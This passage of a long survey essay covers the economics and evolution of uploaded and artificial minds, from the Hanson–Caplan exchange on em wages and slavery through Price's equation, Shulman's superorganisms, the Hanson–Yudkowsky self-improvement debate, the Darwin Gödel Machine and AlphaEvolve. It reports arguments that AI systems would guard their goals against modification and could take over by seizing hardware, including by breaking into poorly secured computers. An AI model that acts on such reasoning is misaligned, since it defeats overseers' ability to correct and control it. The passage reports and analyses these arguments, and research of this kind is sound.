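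Hanson replied that docile workers are not especially productive. He found that docility correlates most strongly with neuroticism, which makes people worse at most jobs, and that neither research on choosing employees nor research on choosing slaves emphasizes it much. The blogger Scott Alexander similarly worried that engineers would remove everything from an upload except its capacity for work. In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson pointed out that workers who take breaks get more done and that people whose minds wander notice problems they were not looking for. These are reasons to doubt that selection would produce something like a robot, at least at first, but they don't show that it would preserve people much like us. Hanson himself expected an unusually work-focused population.

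The dispute over slavery was about whether threats work. Caplan argued that employers today rarely use pain because free workers would leave. Stalin's nuclear scientists could not leave, and they built a bomb quickly under threat of death. Owners of uploads would also know very accurately what each worker could achieve, so they could set demanding targets without punishing many workers who had done their best.

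Hanson answered in *The Future of Slavery*, a blog post reviewing the economic literature. Even where slavery was common, slaves were usually a minority, about 10% of the population in the Roman Empire. Owners used close control and pain mainly for simple work such as rowing galleys or picking cotton. In complex jobs they gave slaves more discretion and often let them keep part of what they earned. He concluded that debt would usually motivate uploads well enough without slavery. He also expected the first uploads to be successful volunteers, who would be unlikely to agree to a scan that destroyed their brains if they expected to be enslaved afterwards.

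The historical record is weaker evidence than it looks, because copying would remove an obstacle that limited slavery in the past. According to the same review, most slaves were captives taken in war, and slave populations usually shrank without new captives because raising children tied up money for too long. Hanson conceded that if the law allowed slavery, copies of a single enslaved upload could fill every job for which slaves were useful. The share of slaves would then depend entirely on how many jobs people do better under threat, and one weapons programme is too little evidence to determine that number.

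Whether uploads are free or owned makes little difference to the level of income. An owner would make another copy whenever its work was worth more than its upkeep, just as a free upload would when wages exceeded its minimum. Both would continue until an extra copy brought in little more than it cost. Ownership would change who received any surplus and which traits spread. Thrift and a love of life would help free uploads multiply, while owned uploads would multiply if they suited their owners.

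Caplan also doubted that biological humans could count on remaining rich owners. He calculated that if each generation of uploads had a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, the chance in a single human year would be around 40%, because so many upload generations would pass. Hanson replied that he had offered only "a reasonable hope" that humans would survive as the retirees of the new economy, and that he could say little about what came after the first year or two.

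### Whether laws could keep wages up

Wages would not fall if governments prevented most of the copying. Hanson accepted this in both works but doubted that governments could do it. In 1994 he argued that without a world government or strong agreements between countries, a ban would only delay uploading until some country allowed it, and that people might copy in secret even if every country agreed. He preferred to tax uploads and copies and give the proceeds to people who lost out from the change. He noted that, counting each copy separately, this would tax the poor to benefit the relatively rich.

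Partial limits might make matters worse. In the opening chapters of *The Age of Em*, Hanson warns that uneven limits on reproduction select for those best at avoiding them. If the right to copy depended on political power, selection would favour types good at getting and keeping power.

Limits would also make cheating more profitable. In *Min Em Wage Enslaves?*, Hanson supposes that an upload costs $10 a year to run but that the law keeps wages at $100. Anyone who stole a copy and forced it to work on a hidden computer could make $90 a year from it. To catch the thief, inspectors would have to keep checking every object that might contain a computer. If wages were close to $10, the thief would gain almost nothing. One reader of *The Future of Slavery* worked out that if uploads earned 0.1% more than their upkeep, an owner who spent that 0.1% on monitoring them would make no profit.

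This is a good argument that some illegal copying would continue, but a weaker one that it would lower wages. Hanson's own upload cities give off enough heat to push hot air into tall clouds, and cooling pipes fill about half of their volume. An illegal workforce large enough to compete with the legal one would be hard to hide. A government might therefore keep legal wages well above the cost of running a copy, even if it failed to protect every stolen copy. It would have much more trouble with a foreign country that allowed unrestricted copying and could sell the same work for a tenth of the price.

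Paying every mind a basic income would fail because, as Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, a population growing through copying would make effectively unlimited claims on public support. If a fund could pay each of its first recipients $10,000 a year, the same fund could pay each mind less than $10 a year once the population had doubled ten times.

An online commenter on *Superintelligence 18*, a reading-group post about Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, proposed giving rights to lineages instead. Each lineage would have a fixed number of votes and a fixed share of the economy as its basic income, however many copies it contained. It would have to support all of them itself, so a lineage that copied itself without limit would impoverish only itself.

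Others in the discussion raised three difficulties. Copies gradually become different people, so they would eventually want to leave and claim their own rights, and a quota on separations would bring back the problem of limiting numbers. Lineages that spent their income on comfort would have to defend their share against lineages that spent everything on competing. And unless lineages with many members were rare, most individuals would belong to them and be poor. The proposal could still protect a minority who chose to stay few and rich, which Hanson's open competition does not guarantee, but only if an authority were strong enough to enforce the shares indefinitely.

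### What carries over to artificial minds

Hanson's assumption that uploads would come first has not held up well. In 2016 he still expected other AI research to be less than halfway to human-level ability when uploads arrived. Nobody has uploaded a human brain, but AI systems that aren't copies of human brains already do a great deal of skilled work. These systems may need no income and have no wish to be copied, so any part of Hanson's argument that depends on human wishes might fail.

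Bill Woolsey, a reader who commented on Caplan's exchange with Hanson, raised this difficulty even for uploads. In Malthus's theory, population grows because people want sex and families. Woolsey asked why anyone would want as many uploads as possible. He argued that sensible people would produce hardware for some purpose and then make only as much software as they needed to run it.

The example of the contract lawyer is a partial answer. She has no particular wish to be copied either, but her copies multiply because their work is worth more than they cost. The owner of an AI system can copy it without even asking. Shulman and Bostrom argue that if people keep producing digital minds of any kind, and the hardware to run them, until the minds earn no more than an additional one costs, wages could fall towards what they call machine subsistence levels as natural resources become scarce. Humans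 might be unable to live on such wages.

Machines may raise human wages before they lower them. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, Hanson modelled machines that at first do only the few jobs in which they have the greatest advantage over people. Human wages rise at this stage because the machines make the remaining human work more productive. As machines take over most jobs, the effect of replacing workers can outweigh this benefit, and wages can fall.

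Woolsey's point does limit the conclusion in another way, because low wages for every worker need not mean poverty for everyone. Parents in a Malthusian population spend extra income on more children until none is left, but the owners of AI systems can stop making copies when another is no longer worth the cost of its hardware, and spend the profits on something else. If humans own the systems and have few children, they could remain rich while wages fell to almost nothing. Caplan made a similar point about uploads, remarking that nobody pities a car company's main shareholders because they don't assemble the cars. People without property or public support would have nothing to protect them from the fall in wages.

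Ownership changes which values are selected more than it changes the level of wages. An AI system that passes all its earnings to its owner gains nothing from thrift, and it need not find a hard life worth living. It spreads if people choose to run it. This selection could be very fast because, as Shulman and Bostrom note, an owner can delete an old system and immediately run the newest version on the same hardware. Hanson's careful long-term investors would have an advantage only among AI systems that kept their earnings and could spend them on copies of themselves.

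## How accurate copying and deliberate design change inheritance

In biology, copying errors produce new variants, and selection then sorts them. Software engineers can copy a program exactly and decide in advance how the next version will differ. Exact copying and deliberate design affect selection in different ways, and Price's equation is a good tool for separating their effects. These differences complicate the conclusion, reached by several writers, that natural selection will fade among post-human minds for lack of copying errors.

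### The two terms of the Price equation

In full, the equation reads:

change in average z = Cov(w, z) ÷ w̄ + E(w × Δz) ÷ w̄

Here z is an individual's value for some trait, w is the number of successors it leaves, and w̄ is the population's average w. Δz is the average z of an individual's successors minus the individual's own z. Cov(w, z), the covariance of w and z, is the average of w × z minus the product of their averages. It is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more successors. E means the average over all parents. Biologists call the first part of the sum the selection term and the second the transmission term.

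*Price's equation made clear* explains that the equation follows from definitions alone, so it holds for any population but predicts nothing by itself. It also applies to things that people change on purpose, such as songs in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*. There, the selection term measures whether songs with a certain feature influence more people, and the transmission term measures how much people's songs differ on average from the songs that influenced them.

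In a hypothetical population split equally between two types of mind, one type has a fitness (w) of 1 and the other 1.1. If z is 1 for the fitter type and 0 for the other, the average z is the fitter type's share of the population. The average of w × z is 0.55, and the average w times the average z is 1.05 × 0.5, or 0.525. The covariance is therefore 0.025. Dividing it by the average fitness, 1.05, gives a selection term of 0.024, so the fitter type's share grows by 2.4 percentage points in one round of copying.

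If a designer now resets one in 22 of the fitter type's new copies (about 4.5%) to the other type, the transmission term becomes −0.024 and the shares don't change. Resetting the same fraction every round keeps them there permanently. Resetting only 1% each round would let the fitter type rise to 89% of the population, while resetting more than one in 11 would eventually eliminate it. A modest amount of redesign can therefore outweigh a sizeable difference in fitness, but only if the designer keeps resetting the fitter type's copies every round.

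Exact copying makes the transmission term zero but leaves the selection term unchanged. The fitter type then gains 2.4 points in the first round and exceeds 99% of the population in round 49. Selection stops only when no differences remain, by which time the fitter type has replaced the others. Exact copying prevents new types from arising, but it also removes the errors that might have slowed selection among existing types.

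### How much selection it takes to build something new

Perry Metzger, a programmer, compared getting rid of Darwinian evolution to "trying to get rid of gravitation". He argued that limited resources and competitors that can pass on their characteristics are enough to create selection pressure. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, replied that the amount of pressure also matters. In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (Yudkowsky, 2007), he used Price's equation to argue that it can be close to zero.

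Corporations compete, die and occasionally found other corporations, but a firm's character depends heavily on its leaders, who can't be copied. If a firm hardly resembles its ancestor from four generations earlier, it has lost whatever selection achieved back then. DNA is copied with about one error per hundred million letters per generation. A gene with a 3% advantage can take 768 generations to spread, and it lasts long enough for other genes to build on it. Bankruptcy removes badly run firms, but Yudkowsky attributed most of the survivors' complex features to human planning.

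His other example was the nanodevice, a machine built from precisely placed molecules. Nanodevices might copy themselves accurately for thousands of generations, but they would hardly differ from one another, and covariance shrinks as differences do. He imagined a fault that saves a device one carbon atom, so that it copies itself in 999.99999 seconds instead of 1,000. A single device and its descendants would use up the atoms in the visible universe in fewer than 270 doublings. By then the faulty line would have gained about two parts in a million on the others. Reproduction would then stop unless devices kept dying and freeing material for new ones.

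Yudkowsky concluded that evolution builds complex adaptations only if things replicate, differ substantially in their characteristics and in how much they reproduce, and pass those characteristics on accurately over many generations. The link between characteristics and reproduction must also persist, and new individuals must keep replacing a large part of the population.

A reader of Yudkowsky's post pointed out that selection can have drastic effects without building anything complex. If nanodevices stop copying only when a separate circuit shuts them down, a single mutation that breaks the circuit could start unlimited growth. Yudkowsky's conditions are a good guide to whether selection could produce a new organ or mental faculty, but a much weaker guide to which existing types will prevail. Hanson's forecast for uploads relies mainly on selection among existing types. Uploads would also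 meet most of Yudkowsky's conditions, because they would inherit their traits exactly, differ a great deal in their willingness to make copies, and die or retire often.

### Replicators that any mutation would break

Copying errors, at least, look easy to suppress. According to the National Research Council's *Build a Synthetic Self-Replicator* (2005), bacteria make about one mistake for every billion DNA letters they copy. If a mind took a million billion bits to store and a copier got one bit in a billion wrong, each copy would contain about a million errors. If the copier made three versions and took the majority value for each bit, an error would survive only where at least two versions had the same bit wrong. If failures are independent, about one copy in 330 would contain any errors. With five versions, about one in a hundred billion would.

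Engineers could also make the remaining errors fatal. Bostrom describes replicators with encrypted control systems, an idea he credits to the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler. Changing one bit of the encrypted instructions scrambles the whole text when the machine decrypts it, so a mutant is almost certain to fail. Encryption is safer than a separate check on the instructions because a machine with a broken checker might go on copying itself, while one that can't decrypt its instructions can't read them. For uploads, Bostrom thinks it may be enough to check several times that a copy is identical to the original before running it.

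Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, add that machines designed by people may be naturally resistant to evolution. Every living organism descends from a long line of ancestors that survived small mutations, so its design tolerates them. Human designers don't need this tolerance, and a small random change to their work usually breaks it. The mathematician John von Neumann gave his theoretical self-copying machine the ability to survive some mutations because he wanted to understand how machines could become more complex. Freitas and Merkle quote Drexler's conclusion that building a replicator able to evolve "would be a distinct and challenging goal".

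Uploads are a harder case because they would be copies of evolved brains. People keep functioning after losing neurons, taking drugs or learning a language. Encryption can protect an upload's stored file, but the running mind would still tolerate many small changes, some of which could affect how willing it is to make copies of itself.

Errors can also spread without changing the instructions. Freitas and Merkle cite a warning from the nanotechnology researcher Chris Phoenix that a badly built robot arm might tend to build arms with the same fault. Yudkowsky compared such faults to prions, misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold, but he doubted that the faults would often make a device reproduce much faster.

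Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, advises against building any replicator that can survive mutation or evolve. One safeguard he describes is to build machines that store no instructions of their own and have to receive them in encrypted form from outside. But he warns that a 99.99% effective ban could leave development to the 0.01% who evaded it. A builder who wants a replicator to spread has no reason to include the safeguards.

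### Minds that protect their goals

An intelligent agent might also refuse to let its own goals change. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro predicted in *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) that almost all AI systems would protect their utility functions from modification. A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome according to how desirable it is. In a talk, *The Basic AI Drives* (2009), he gave the example of a program whose goals include playing both chess and checkers. To choose between the games, it has to weigh them against each other, and a utility function makes those weights explicit.

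An agent that can rewrite its own goal has a reason to keep that goal, because it judges any change by what it wants now. For example, an agent that wants the world to contain as many paperclips as possible would refuse to rewrite itself to want staples, because it would then make fewer paperclips. The same reasoning applies when it copies itself or designs a successor. It would want the successor to be more capable but to have the same goal.

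Omohundro acknowledged exceptions. An agent vulnerable to blackmail might do better by giving itself an overwhelming aversion to paying and proving to possible blackmailers that it has done so. Randal Koene, who works on brain emulation, expects goal changes to be more common. In *Embracing competitive developments* (Koene, 2011), he predicts that some minds will learn to modify their own reward mechanisms in response to new information, and says that humans have already begun to do so. He also thinks that, in a world of competition at every scale, a mind most needs a consistent reward mechanism oriented towards survival.

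If Omohundro is right, goals would pass from one generation to the next more faithfully than any gene. This would keep each lineage's values from drifting, but it wouldn't protect the population from selection among goals, which requires goals to be stable. A lineage that wants above all to multiply would guard that goal as carefully as one that wants to write music. If the first leaves more successors, the share rule applies to the two of them, and neither will change its goal.

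### Parents who choose genomes

Biological descendants might take control of inheritance too. The philosopher David Pearce argues in *The Biointelligence Explosion* (2012) that prospective parents will choose their children's genes for their expected effects on behaviour. Parents would first screen embryos and later edit or design genomes, and he expects these choices to replace the "blind" genetic roulette of natural selection. He thinks children would become happier and more intelligent with each generation because parents would prefer those traits. This could take hundreds or perhaps thousands of years, he says, but he expects adults who edit their own genes to change faster.

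Design can also combine genetic changes that are each harmful alone but useful together. Natural selection tends to remove the first change before the second appears, whereas a designer can make both at once. Pearce gives the possible example of mice with extra copies of the NR2B gene, which learn better but seem to feel more pain. Someone who wanted the better learning might add a second change that reduces sensitivity to pain.

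In Price's equation, the parents' choices belong mostly to the transmission term, because they make children differ from their parents without changing how many children anyone has, although Pearce calls them a new kind of selection pressure. Their effect could easily be stronger than selection's. For example, if a fully heritable trait has a standard deviation of 15 points and people who score 15 points higher have 10% fewer children, selection lowers the average by 1.5 points per generation. If parents also choose children who score five points higher than their children otherwise would, the average rises by 3.5 points instead.

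The calculation assumes that all parents push in the same direction. If one family in a thousand chooses traits that lead its descendants to have twice as many children as everyone else, and each generation makes the same choice, those descendants will be the majority after ten generations. Every child is exactly what its parents wanted, so nothing about this process is blind. Pearce uses this kind of reasoning elsewhere in the essay, when he says that a campaign for human extinction through voluntary childlessness must fail because of selection pressure, since the people who reject the campaign will have the children.

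### Where new variants would still come from

Even a population that copied itself perfectly and never edited its genes or code would keep producing new variants. A mind that learns is no longer identical to the file it started from. Bostrom lists several ways a fitness-maximising character might appear where no one had noticed one before. An individual might develop it while growing up, acquire it from a new idea, or get it as a side effect of an enhancement. Uploads might also exchange mental modules, such as those for language or planning, and unfamiliar combinations could behave in ways nobody predicted.

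Freitas and Merkle treat both learning and the exchange of information as dangers, because they think a replicator becomes less safe as it gathers information from more sources and passes more of it to its offspring. Engineers can leave these abilities out of a machine that makes bricks, but a mind that does skilled work has to be able to learn.

Making such changes rarer helps little. A lineage with a 10% advantage that starts as one in a million becomes the majority after 145 generations, and one that starts a thousand times rarer needs only 73 more. Chance gives some protection, because a single mutant's line often dies out while it is still small. Yudkowsky puts the probability that a mutation with a 3% advantage takes over at about 6%. But a large population has many chances to produce the mutation again. Rarity makes a lasting difference only when the change is so unlikely that it may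 never happen. Error correction could make random copying errors that unlikely, but nobody has a comparable method for changes that come from learning.

In a footnote, Bostrom suggests what he calls a safety pact. Before altering itself, an agent gives others it trusts the power to undo the alteration if they believe its former self would have disapproved. An upload could appoint an unaltered copy of itself to do this. The copy would know the original's values better than any outsider, and keeping it in storage until needed would prevent it from drifting. Such a pact could work well for an agent that wants to remain as it is, but it does nothing about agents that want to change. An overseer might also have trouble telling whether a value had been corrupted or had changed because the agent learned something.

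Bostrom thinks a society might have to ban individual experimentation, enhancement and social reorganisation to rule out new variants altogether. He considers such a static world undesirable in itself, and the ban might not work because the founding population would already be varied. Some people alive today would upload themselves if they could, make many copies, and give up leisure to spread faster. Exact copying would preserve that willingness like any other trait, and lenders with foresight might seek such people out. Bostrom sees no way to remove them from the population that is both practical and ethical, so he gives preventing new variants only an auxiliary role.

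Designers add a further source of variety, because they disagree and compete. If a hundred firms each planned their artificial minds in complete detail, leaving nothing to chance, some designs would still sell better than others, and their makers would earn more money to spend on the next generation. The mix of minds would then depend on which designs succeeded as well as on what the designers intended. A firm could predict the winning design and build it first, which would avoid the failed attempts, but the same traits would prevail as under trial and error.

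Deliberate design therefore produces different results from natural selection only if the designers want something other than what competition rewards and can survive the disadvantage of choosing it. For example, a breeder who owns all the dogs can produce a breed that would never survive in the wild, but one whose dogs must win races to keep him in business has much less choice.

### Copies that act as one

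Copying also allows a kind of cooperation that is rare among humans. Carl Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) considers groups of uploads, which he calls superorganisms, whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. In a talk the same year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, he extended the argument to intelligent software in general and compared these groups with social insects.

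The first advantage is productivity. A person works much better when rested and interested than when tired or bored. A superorganism could save a worker's state at its best moment, start a copy from that state for each short task, and delete the copy afterward. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. It could also teach thousands or millions of copies by different methods, keep the most successful as the template for the next generation, and delete the others. Uploads concerned with their own survival would object to both practices.

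Deletion also keeps the group's values stable. Copies of one mind start with the same loyalties but gradually diverge as their experiences differ. If each copy runs only briefly before a fresh one from the same saved state replaces it, these differences never accumulate. In Price's equation, the group corrects the transmission term by resetting every copy, whereas the designer in the earlier example had to reset only one in 22.

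Many uploads might accept this arrangement. Some philosophers hold that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, which a copy could provide. Shulman cites a survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought the person dies. Other uploads might believe they would die but think the cause worth dying for, as some soldiers do. Even an upload that cared only about its own future copies would have a reason to make them care about one another. If it values two copies equally, it does best when each values the other as much as itself.

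In a market where wages only just cover the cost of hardware, a small advantage would be enough to drive out everyone else. Suppose a computer rents for $100 and an independent upload earns $100 by using it. A superorganism that produces $120 of work on the same machine can bid the rent up to $110 and still profit, and the independent upload can no longer afford to run. The advantage could be larger still in war. If a surprise attack would destroy the enemy but kill 90% of the attacker's members, self-concerned individuals would each face a nine in ten chance of death. A superorganism could regard the losses as ordinary deletions and replace the dead as soon as it had built new hardware.

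Selection would then act mainly on groups. *The genetical theory of multilevel selection* explains that Price's equation can describe this, because its "individuals" are whatever entities selection acts on. Members of a superorganism would not compete with one another to leave successors, since the group would decide which copies to make. The groups would still differ in wealth, skill and values, and the more productive ones would take over a growing share of the hardware.

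Superorganisms might evolve rather slowly in Yudkowsky's sense. A superorganism can grow without ever founding another, so competition among a few hundred of them could eliminate most without producing the long series of generations that complex adaptations need. Much of the rapid change would come from experiments inside each superorganism, where the group itself chooses which copies to keep.

Hanson doubted that superorganisms would grow very large. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, he observed that values tend to be more uniform within one brain than within a family, and within a firm than within a nation. This suggests that shared values become harder to maintain as groups grow. Copies that specialise in different tasks also learn different things, and there may be no easy way to merge their knowledge into one mind. A group that kept returning to a single saved state would lose much of that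 knowledge. He thought property rights, contracts and trade could secure most of the same gains more easily. For example, an upload could agree before being copied that the copy's life would end when it could no longer pay for its hardware.

The objection about learning is serious for research or management, where workers improve over years, but weaker for work that a copy can finish in an hour. Hanson's own forecast includes vast numbers of copies that last a day, and he accepted that workers copied from the same trained upload would coordinate somewhat more easily. The disagreement is mostly about whether such cooperation would extend beyond a single trade. Nobody has evidence about that from actual uploads, and social insects and human firms are distant analogies.

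Competition between superorganisms could still change what they value. Shulman argued that, without a singleton, any alteration that made a group more productive could let it expand enormously, and a group that fell behind might no longer be able to pay for its hardware. Competition could therefore force groups to adopt alterations that raised output at some risk of insanity or a change of values. Even a superorganism that knew how to preserve its values perfectly might have to take that risk to survive. Shulman thought superorganisms might well try to form a singleton to escape this pressure, and that their stable, shared values would make one easier to create. But those values might already have changed a great deal by the time they succeeded.

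## Recursive self-improvement and the speed of change

The superorganisms that Shulman imagined would improve by making many copies of a mind, testing them and keeping the best. A mind that understood its own program might not need the copies. It could find a fault in its own reasoning and correct it. If the corrected version were also better at finding faults, the next improvement would come sooner. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that a single system improving this way could surpass all its rivals within weeks, leaving no competing systems for natural selection to act on. Hanson disagreed, and their exchange of blog posts later became a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is slang for very rapid self-improvement.

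### Change within a single mind

Natural selection changes a population by changing who belongs to it, but a mind that edits itself changes without any births or deaths. In Price's equation, the covariance term is zero for a population of one, because neither the trait nor the number of successors can vary between members. If the mind raises its score on some test from 100 to 110, the transmission term accounts for all ten points.

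Editing can also be much faster than selection. Yudkowsky observed in the debate that selection takes hundreds of generations to do anything, whereas a human programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon. *Hard takeoff* (Yudkowsky, 2008) gives part of the reason. If one adaptation largely determines who succeeds in breeding, other adaptations can have little effect on breeding success, so selection can't push hard on many traits at once. A designer can correct several faults in the same afternoon and choose each correction for what it will make possible later.

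### The argument for a runaway system

Yudkowsky distinguished the process that makes improvements from the things it improves. Natural selection produced cats, but cats don't make natural selection work better. The rare products that did improve it, such as sex, opened new eras in the history of life. Human brains produced science, but scientists still think with the same kind of brain as the first farmers. An AI that could rewrite its entire program would have no part that its own improvements couldn't change.

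He compared the difference to reinvesting interest. Something that improves at a constant rate m gains m × t in time t. If the rate of improvement is instead proportional to the current level, the level grows as e^(mt). With m = 1, the first process gains 10 in ten units of time, while the second multiplies its starting level by about 22,000.

A reader of *Hard takeoff* objected that m could have any value, so the equation does not distinguish slow from fast. That is correct, but Yudkowsky's argument depends more on whether improvements lead to further improvements. For example, if a system's first improvement were worth 10 points and each later one were worth half as much as the one before, its total gain would never exceed 20 points. If each improvement were instead 1.2 times as large as the last, the total would pass 1,800 points after 20 rounds.

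Yudkowsky gave two examples of self-improvement that soon stops. A compiler, which translates code into machine instructions, might make itself 50% faster by processing its own code, but it could do this only once. Eurisko, an early AI program that could revise its own rules of thumb, made a few useful revisions and then stalled. He expected AI to keep stalling like this until it crossed a threshold and then to improve explosively, much as a pile of uranium starts a chain reaction once it is large enough. He thought steady growth at a pace familiar to humans was unlikely, because it would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength.

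The two outcomes are less distinct if people keep contributing improvements of their own. If each improvement leads to another half as large, a human idea eventually produces twice the improvement it would alone, and if each leads to another nine-tenths as large, it produces ten times as much. Progress would therefore speed up considerably before AI could sustain it without help. A commenter on the post similarly expected a more gradual rise if people added skills to an AI one by one.

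But Yudkowsky had other reasons to expect a sudden jump. Human ancestors' brains grew about fivefold in five million years, but an AI might spread onto 5,000 times as much hardware in five minutes, by renting it or by breaking into poorly secured computers. He guessed that 10,000 times the computing power might make an AI improve only ten times faster, but every later improvement would then run on the larger machine. He also thought one large mind could do things that many small ones could not. Four chimpanzees together can't do what one human can, and a thousand scientists who divide a field's papers among themselves can't connect the ideas in them as well as one mind that has read them all.

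Hanson summarised the resulting forecast as a single AI going from weak and unnoticed to taking over the world within a few weeks. Yudkowsky replied that a week only sounds short to humans. An ordinary processor can carry out about a million billion operations, one after another, in that time.

### Hanson's case for many improvers

Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises Hanson's view that the AI revolution would be gradual, with many people inventing technologies that others build on, as in the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Hanson began the debate with an imaginary company, UberTool. It plans to develop a set of tools that improve one another, keep the improvements secret, and emerge only when it can dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance.

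The nearest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Yet the team never became radically more productive, even at improving its own tools, and it broke up after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

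Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools fed too little back into the process that was improving them. They helped his team work but didn't improve anyone's brain. Copying also poses a problem for Hanson's argument, because a company with a million copies of an AI researcher would have its own large community to supply many of the small insights. But the copies might all overlook the same things, and they couldn't fully replace outside users.

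Hanson also listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the others. The gap tends to widen if earlier wins make later ones easier, if quality depends on a few crucial choices, or if the law stops rivals from sharing information. It tends to narrow if information leaks, if competitors use common standards, or if they buy inputs from one another. All known life on Earth seems to descend from a single form that eliminated all others. Farming and industry spread far more evenly, which Hanson attributed mainly to information leaking more easily.

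Dependence on suppliers would also make a secret takeover harder. Hanson pointed out that an AI relying on distant factories would struggle to build equipment unnoticed. Yudkowsky suggested that it could order a few proteins by post from commercial laboratories and use them to start its own manufacturing system. Hanson replied that this assumed extraordinary intelligence in a week-old machine.

Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what counts as evidence. Hanson wanted to use concepts that economists had tested for decades on human growth. Yudkowsky objected that such models ignore the internal workings of each worker, so they leave out what happens when someone redesigns those workings. Eight years later, Hanson was still unpersuaded. In a passage from *The Age of Em* that the researcher Luke Muehlhauser quotes, Hanson compares the idea of a local intelligence explosion to "a super-villain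 comic book plot". He adds that in 60 years of AI research, a system's high-level architecture had made only a modest difference to its performance.

### Programs that rewrite their own code

Researchers have since built systems that improve parts of themselves. One early idea, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, was a program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change would help. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced them with tests. Their system begins with a single coding agent, consisting of a language model and the code that lets it run commands and edit files. The model stays the same throughout, and only the code around it changes. Each round has four steps:

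1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. A high score raises an agent's chance of being the parent, and having many offspring already lowers it.
2. The parent studies the records of its own test attempts, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code.
3. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks. If it does well enough it receives 50 more, and on one of the two benchmarks the best agents go on to attempt 200.
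4. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code. If not, the system discards it.

After 80 rounds, the success rate on SWE-bench, a set of problems from real software projects, had risen from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves more precise editing tools and learned to attempt a task several times and choose the best answer. These changes also helped a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved 19% of the tasks with the original code and 59.5% with the evolved code. A single run on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

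All three of Lewontin's conditions hold here. The agents differ, each inherits most of its code from its parent, and some leave more offspring than others. The parent stays unchanged in the archive while an altered copy is tested, even though people call this self-improvement.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a version closer to a single mind rewriting itself, in which each working agent replaced the one before. It did worse, because one bad edit made later improvements harder. In the full system, the best agent's ancestors included two that scored lower than their parents. In another version, the original agent wrote all the changes, even after its descendants had improved. Progress soon tapered off, so part of the full system's gain came from agents getting better at improving agents, as Yudkowsky's argument requires.

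In the earlier system, people wrote the procedure that turned test results into instructions for the next change, and the agents couldn't alter it. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let the agents edit this procedure too. The new system did about as well as its predecessor at coding and could also improve at other work. Its score for predicting which research papers conferences had accepted rose from zero to 0.71, partly because it learned to give answers in the required format, which the first agent had failed to do. Without an archive, the typical score stayed at zero.

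The agents also learned methods of improvement that worked on new tasks, such as keeping a memory of what they had tried. In 50 rounds, the original agent made no progress at producing programs that grade solutions to olympiad mathematics problems, while agents that had evolved on other tasks made substantial progress. Zhang and colleagues caution that their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement. The underlying model and the tests were still fixed, as was the rule for choosing parents in the main experiments.

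*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes other successors. The Huxley-Gödel Machine rates an agent by its clade, the agent and its descendants, so an agent with mediocre scores can still rate highly if its descendants perform well. Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while working on a problem, which is closer to change within one individual.

The experiments are small, but they suggest that trial and selection remain useful when a system can't reliably predict which changes will help. A mind with much better foresight would need fewer trials.

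### AlphaEvolve and the choice of a measure

AlphaEvolve uses a similar method to improve programs other than itself. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), a fast language model suggests many changes to a program while a more capable one suggests better ones. An automatic evaluator runs and scores each new version. The system stores the results in a database and makes further changes to the promising programs.

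One of AlphaEvolve's programs found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's 1969 method. The program took 15 mutations to evolve. When mathematicians and engineers tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%.

Google also used AlphaEvolve to speed up AI development. It made one important operation in Gemini models 23% faster, which cut their training time by 1%. Since Gemini models power AlphaEvolve, this is a case of AI improving the process that produces it, though the effect is small. At 1% per generation, halving the training time would take 69 generations of models. A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the company regularly used the system to help design its next AI chips. In two days, the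 system had also found better rules for managing computer memory, which had previously taken people months. Results for individual tasks don't reveal how much AI speeds up AI research as a whole, but they are evidence that AI is improving the hardware used to develop it as well as the software.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares AlphaEvolve's loop to natural selection and notes that the user typically supplies the evaluator, which acts as the fitness function. A program therefore survives by scoring well on a test that someone chose, not by getting hold of computers or persuading anyone to copy it. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts spent many months discovering which goals and scoring rules would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

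Müller, Steels and Szathmáry call this a breeder scenario, in which humans set the selection criteria and control reproduction. They contrast it with an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises in open environments and human control weakens. AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine both fit the breeder scenario. People can therefore direct the results, but only as far as their tests measure what they care about. Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark leaves out safety, repeated self-modification could amplify the omission with each generation.

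Competition can also influence the choice of test. Google rewarded programs that saved computing time because computing time is expensive, and its rivals have the same reason to do so.

### How far ahead the leaders are

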